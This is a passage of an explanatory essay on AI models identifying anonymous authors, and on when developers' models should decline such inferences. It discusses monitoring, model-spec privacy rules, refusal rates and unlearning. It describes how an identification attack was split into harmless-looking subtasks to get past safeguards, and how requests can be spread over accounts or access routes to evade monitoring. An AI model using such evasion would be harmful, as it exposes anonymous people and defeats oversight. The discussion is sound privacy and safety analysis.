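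None of these steps stops a paper's authors from trying to identify their reviewers, because authors have to receive the criticism in some form. Conferences can punish authors for acting on what they find. In November 2025 a fault in OpenReview, a website that manages reviewing for many conferences, exposed the names of ICLR reviewers. The organizers threatened to reject the papers of anyone who exploited the leak and to ban them from future conferences. A similar rule could cover names obtained from a model, but it would be harder to enforce, because an author can ask a model in private and retaliate years later. Authors can also still use a model on reviews that conferences have already published.

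### Monitoring by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their users' conversations for misuse and ban accounts, as they did in the cases above. Unlike the other measures, monitoring can help people whose writing a model has already learned, because the company can still block a request or ban the person who makes it.

Monitoring works best against someone who states their purpose or makes many similar requests. Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the attack on the interviewed scientists into tasks that looked harmless separately, such as summarizing a project and searching for related papers. A monitor would have to connect those tasks to notice the attack, and a user can spread them over several accounts or companies. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, since the company has to examine conversations in which people may have confided far more than they would post on a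 forum.

An attacker can avoid monitoring by downloading an open model. For now, open models are much worse at naming authors, as DeepSeek's low scores showed. They are more useful for inferring some personal facts. Even the older Llama 3.3 usually identified a ChatGPT user's country. If a future open model matches Fable, its developer will not be able to withdraw downloaded copies or see who uses them to name reviewers.

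## 2026: when should a model decline to infer?

AI companies that monitor conversations can ban a user who uses a model to identify an anonymous person, but the model may already have given the name by then. Companies could also train their models to decline. They would have to decide which inferences a model should refuse to share, and find out whether it can recognize those cases from the limited context it has.

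### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganized it around five values on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms.

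The new version also borrows Nissenbaum's term "contextual integrity". Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that OpenAI asks for it when a model draws on memories or earlier conversations, because a detail that suits a private reply may be out of place in an email. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes OpenAI's example, in which a user who once told ChatGPT that she was pregnant later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The model has to leave the pregnancy out. Leaving out the word may not be enough, because a colleague could guess if the message asks for somewhere that serves no raw fish.

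Cornelißen lists several rules about the user's own information. A model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction. If users ask how the model used the information it had about them, it should answer fully and accurately.

The previous version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told models not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about other people, even if the information was somewhere online. This was a "root" rule, which neither developers nor users can override. What counted as private depended partly on context, so a model could give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, which include a ban on using the models for mass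 surveillance, are unchanged. In explaining why root rules exist, the new version puts more emphasis on the exposure of private information. Mowshowitz considers this a mistake because it puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm.

The 2025 rule was mostly about disclosing facts that already existed somewhere, but one of its examples involved inferring email addresses. A user wants the contact details of everyone at a company called Acme. In a reply that OpenAI marked as a violation, the model plans to collect employees' names from LinkedIn, generate likely email addresses from them, and send test messages to see which ones bounce. Naming the person behind an unsigned post similarly involves inferring an unpublished fact from public material.

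Anthropic and Google state their rules in more general terms. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance in a long list of values for Claude to weigh, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids collecting private information without permission. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but allows exceptions for purposes such as education and science. These rules are broad enough to cover identifying an anonymous critic, but they leave a lot to the judgement of the model or the company.

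OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules, using those developers' models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. The test covered more than 100 rules on many subjects, so it is weak evidence about privacy in particular. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The example of the pregnant user arguably has an obvious answer, since hardly anyone would want ChatGPT to tell her colleagues.

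### How often models refuse

Models rarely refuse to name an author. Desai and colleagues asked models who wrote each text, told them to answer even when unsure, and gave no reason for asking. Fable and Opus refused more often than the other models, but on fewer than 2% of documents. Anthropic's models had refused at a similarly low rate in Staab and colleagues' 2023 test of inferring personal facts.

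The few refusals also did little to protect people who wrote under pseudonyms. Anthropic's systems blocked 24 of Fable's answers, 20 of them about journal reviews and only three about Reddit comments. They blocked 30 of Opus's answers, 28 of them about journal reviews. The reviewers had signed their reviews, so naming them exposed nobody, whereas the Reddit users had pseudonyms. The reviews' technical subject matter, rather than the request for a name, may have triggered the blocks.

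Besides the blocked answers, Fable refused 11 times and gave "anonymous" as the author 151 times. Only 50 of these 162 replies mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. The "anonymous" answers mostly cited a lack of evidence, and a model that declines for that reason will presumably give the name once it improves at the task.

How often Fable answered also depended on how the researchers accessed it. Through the API, it gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, or about 1%. Through Claude Code, it gave none for 323 of them, or 26%. The model and the comments were the same, so the likely cause is the surrounding software, such as the instructions that Claude Code adds to each request. If so, Anthropic could make refusals much more common without retraining the model. But Fable still answered about three quarters of the requests made through Claude Code, and an attacker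 can choose whichever route leads to fewer refusals.

Refusals are harder to count in attacks that search the web. When Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists Anthropic had interviewed, their agent gave no name for 22 of them. The researchers count refusals and abstentions together, so some of the 22 may have stayed anonymous because a safeguard stopped the agent and others because its search failed.

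### Five requests

More refusals would help only if models refused the right requests. The table applies contextual integrity to five cases. In the first four, the model is the sender, because it supplies a fact that nobody gave it. In the fifth, the service produces the fact for its own use.

| Request | Subject | Recipient | Information | Transmission principle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
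| A rejected author asks who wrote a review | The reviewer | The author whose paper they judged | A name | Confidentiality, which the conference promised | Decline |
| A stranger asks who is behind a forum account that describes abuse | The survivor | Unknown, possibly the abuser | A name | Pseudonymity: readers may know the story but not the person | Decline |
| A historian asks who wrote an unsigned essay from 1788 | A politician long dead | Scholars and their readers | A name | A pen name that no longer protects anyone | Answer |
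| A writer asks whether a draft gives them away | The writer | The writer | Revealing clues | The writer's own request | Answer, but without naming anyone |
| A chatbot service estimates whether a user is under 18 | The user | The service | An age group | Protection of children, with notice to users | Allow for this purpose only |

Peer review is the clearest case for declining to identify a writer, because reviewer anonymity is a well-established norm and peer review would suffer if reviewers couldn't rely on it. Authors with a legitimate complaint, for instance that a reviewer keeps demanding citations to the reviewer's own work, can take it to the editor, who already knows the reviewer's name, so a refusal does them little harm. A model can usually recognize a review from its text, but it can't determine whether the user is the rejected author, an editor checking for a conflict of interest,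 or the reviewer.

With the abuse survivor, the model's ignorance of the recipient matters most. The person asking could be a friend who wants to help or the violent partner the survivor escaped from, and both could send the same message. Let p be the chance that the person asking is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous person gets the name, and B the benefit if a harmless one does. Declining is better when:

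p × H > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as:

p > B / (B + H)

If the harm H is 1,000 times the benefit B, the model should decline whenever p exceeds about 0.1%, even if 999 of every 1,000 people who ask mean well. Nobody can measure H and B precisely, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values. A well-meaning stranger also gains little from the name, because they can reply on the forum or alert its moderators.

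By the same formula, the model should answer the historian. Publishing the name of someone who died two centuries ago harms almost nobody, so H is close to zero and the model should answer even a fairly suspicious request. It can't be certain that the essay is as old as the user claims, but spelling, subject and references usually make a recent text easy to spot. The decision would be harder for letters by dissidents from the 1970s, who may still be alive and in danger. In all such cases, the main risk is a wrong answer that sounds authoritative. For a famous text such as the Federalist Papers, the model may be repeating what historians have concluded, so a scholar should not count its answer as independent evidence.

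When a writer tests their own draft, as Piper did, telling them what it reveals is appropriate because the information is about them and goes to them. The test may also be their best chance to find out before they post the draft. But the model can't verify who wrote it, and a stalker could paste in a victim's post and claim to have written it.

OpenAI's 2025 rules on political persuasion addressed a similar problem. They barred its models from tailoring persuasion to a particular person, even if the user claimed to be that person, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by posing as the target.

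A model can still help the writer without naming anyone. It can point out the clues in the draft and suggest changes, as the attacker does in adversarial anonymization. Writers can also ask for a familiarity rating of their own name, which doesn't connect the name to any particular text. The list of clues could help a stalker, but much less than a name would. Letting users supply a name for the model to confirm would be a mistake, because an angry author could then try every name on the list of ICML reviewers.

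### Estimating a user's age

Age estimation differs from the other cases because the service infers age for its own use, usually without being asked. The 2025 Model Spec allowed OpenAI to vary its rules by user characteristics such as age, which requires a way to find out a user's age. In January 2026 the company began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT, using signals such as how long an account had existed and what time of day it was active. Users who seemed to be under 18 got a more restricted version, and adults could correct a mistake by verifying their age with a selfie.

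Estimating a user's age to protect children is easy to defend, since a chatbot that treats a child as an adult can do real harm. But that purpose justifies only a rough estimate, used for nothing else. Passing the estimate to advertisers would change both the recipient and the purpose.

The service can't see a user's actual age. Lee's test with the formal 17-year-old showed how badly models can misjudge a single text, and although a service has far more evidence, it will still make mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 users are under 18, and that the system flags 90% of them along with 5% of the adults. It would flag 900 children and 450 adults, so a third of the users it restricted would be adults. It would also miss 100 children. These rates are made up, but mistakes like these are why the service should tell users about the estimate and let them challenge it.

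To correct a wrong guess, an adult also has to give up some privacy by providing a picture of their face, which reveals more than the age group the service was trying to infer. It's therefore important that whoever checks the picture deletes it and doesn't use it for anything else.

### Why train models to decline

Models have made it easier to identify people, and refusals could restore some of the difficulty. If a model declined to trace a survivor of abuse, the attacker would have to go back to slower methods, and many attackers would probably give up. Desai and colleagues name whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse as people whose safety can depend on not being identified.

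A wrongful refusal also does less harm than an inference the model should have refused to make. A user who is wrongly refused can explain the situation to an editor or a moderator, or try another source, but an abuse survivor whose former partner has learned their name and city may have to move. Refusal is one of the few defences that can still work after the writer has published and the model has been trained.

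Refusals also prevent false accusations. Even when Fable is fairly confident, it sometimes names the wrong person. A wrong name may be acceptable in a literary puzzle, but an author who blames a colleague for a harsh review has no way to check the name, and the colleague may never learn of the accusation.

Many refusals would do little harm to honest users if the model offered other help. In OpenAI's 2025 example about the mayor, the model declines to give her personal number, but gives the official contact details and offers to help the user get in touch through them. A model could similarly decline to name a reviewer but help the author write an appeal. Desai and colleagues want developers to make their models refuse these requests more often, and told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

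### Why refusals may fail or do harm

Some people have good reasons to unmask an author. Journalists expose hoaxes such as "Gay Girl in Damascus", and the public may have a strong interest in knowing that a politician runs an anonymous account to smear opponents. Researchers also need to test whether models can identify authors. Desai and colleagues sent models thousands of requests to name the writers of unsigned texts, and the models had no way to distinguish these from attacks. If the models had refused them all, the researchers could not have warned anyone. Developers could give vetted researchers and reporters separate access, but a company would then decide who counts as a journalist.

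Contextual integrity treats a journalist and a stalker as different recipients, but a model has only the user's word for which one is asking. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI told models to assume the best intentions when a request is ambiguous. It accepted that a model might then answer a request described one way and refuse the same request described another way. For instance, a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get an answer, although a thief could ask the same thing. OpenAI regarded this as misuse by the user and could take action against the account.

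That approach suits general information better than names. An attacker can do all the damage they want with one correct name, which is rarely true of a list of shoplifting methods, and banning the account afterwards doesn't help the victim. For a living private person who is trying to stay anonymous, it would be safer for the model to give the same answer whatever purpose the user states, so that an attacker gains nothing by lying. Honest reporters would lose the model's help with such cases, though they could still investigate in other ways.

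A rule against naming authors could easily be too broad. People constantly ask who wrote a poem or a speech, and a model that treated every such question as a threat would be irritating and no safer. For example, the blocks on signed journal reviews were refusals in cases where naming the author would have harmed no one. A better rule would depend on whether the author is alive and seems to want anonymity, which a model can often judge from the text.

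Attackers can also avoid asking for a name by splitting up the task, as Li did, though Lermen and colleagues later succeeded without splitting it. Someone with an anonymous review could ask which of its arguments are unusual, then which researchers have published those arguments, then which of those researchers use British spelling. Each question is reasonable on its own. Mowshowitz notes that the new Model Spec tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. That rule could stop an agent from dividing up a forbidden task itself, but not a person who spreads the questions over several conversations.

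Nor can a developer make other companies' models refuse. If only a share q of dangerous users would give up after a refusal, the condition for declining becomes:

p × q × H > (1 − p) × B

If the harm is still 1,000 times the benefit and q is one in ten, the model should decline when p exceeds about 1%, up from 0.1%. Refusing would still be right in the abuse survivor's case unless dangerous users were very rare, but the case for refusing would be weaker in milder situations. At present q may be fairly high for authorship attribution, because open models are still much worse at it. If open models catch up, attackers will lose little by switching to them.

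### Withholding, acting and knowing

A model that refuses to name an author may have worked out the name anyway. Training can reduce how often a model states such things, as Lan and colleagues showed for personal details in messages. But Mireshghallah reports in *From Black and White to Gray* that in 51% of the errors models made on the 2023 benchmark ConfAIde, the model had acknowledged that the information was private. Developers therefore have to train and test what a model does with private information, as well as whether it can identify the privacy norm. Mireshghallah adds that privacy is harder to train than mathematics or programming because there is often no single correct answer to check against.

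Even a well-trained refusal can reveal who wrote a text if the model refuses only when it recognizes the writer. Suppose an angry author asks about each suspected reviewer in turn. If the model answers "no" for the wrong names and declines to comment on the right one, it has identified the reviewer. To avoid this, it would have to decline for every name. It also shouldn't claim that it can't tell when it can, since honesty about a model's knowledge is another of OpenAI's five values. It could instead reply "I don't identify anonymous reviewers" each time, which is true and doesn't reveal whether the name is right.

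Acting on an inference is a separate problem from stating it. A hiring assistant might infer from a gap in an applicant's employment that she has young children, and rank her lower without ever mentioning children. A rule against stating private facts would not help her. Asking the assistant wouldn't reliably expose the problem either, as *Reading Between the Prompts* showed. A better test is to change only the clue, for example by closing the employment gap, and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the clue matters, though the test doesn't necessarily show why.

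When a model infers something about the user, not telling them can make things worse. An adult whom ChatGPT takes for a child needs to know about the guess to correct it. This fits OpenAI's rule that models should explain how they used the information they have about a user. Disclosing an inference about somebody else would be harmful, so a model has to distinguish whose information it is handling before it decides what to disclose.

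The strongest protection would be a model that couldn't make the inference. Developers already filter some personal information out of training data. OpenAI (2025) says it excludes websites that mainly collect personal or sensitive information about people. In April 2026 it released Privacy Filter, a model that can remove details such as names and bank account numbers from text, including training text, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026).

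Neither measure targets authorship attribution. Forum posts and newspaper columns may stay in the training data because they don't come from sites for looking people up. Removing the names could help more, because a model can't connect someone's style to their name if it has never seen the two together. But removing names everywhere would also prevent the model from learning who wrote well-known books and articles.

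Indirect evidence suggests that keeping a writer out of the training data would prevent a model from identifying them. Opus could not name the author of any of the 91 stories by writers it did not know, or the user behind any comment from a Reddit account with no activity on that forum in the previous year. But these people differed from the recognized writers in other ways, such as how much they had written. Desai and colleagues trained no models, so they could not test what happens when a developer deliberately leaves someone out.

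Removing information about a writer from a trained model is hard. Methods for this, known as unlearning, often suppress the information without erasing it, and further training can bring it back. A developer would also need to know whom to remove. People who write under several pseudonyms would have to list them all, which would create the kind of record linking their pseudonyms that they were trying to avoid.

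None of this would prevent inferences from content. A model identifies a writer's style from their other writing, but it works out their city from general knowledge about places and events. Even if a developer removed everything the nurse ever posted, the model could still look up which city has a number 11 tram that serves a hospital.
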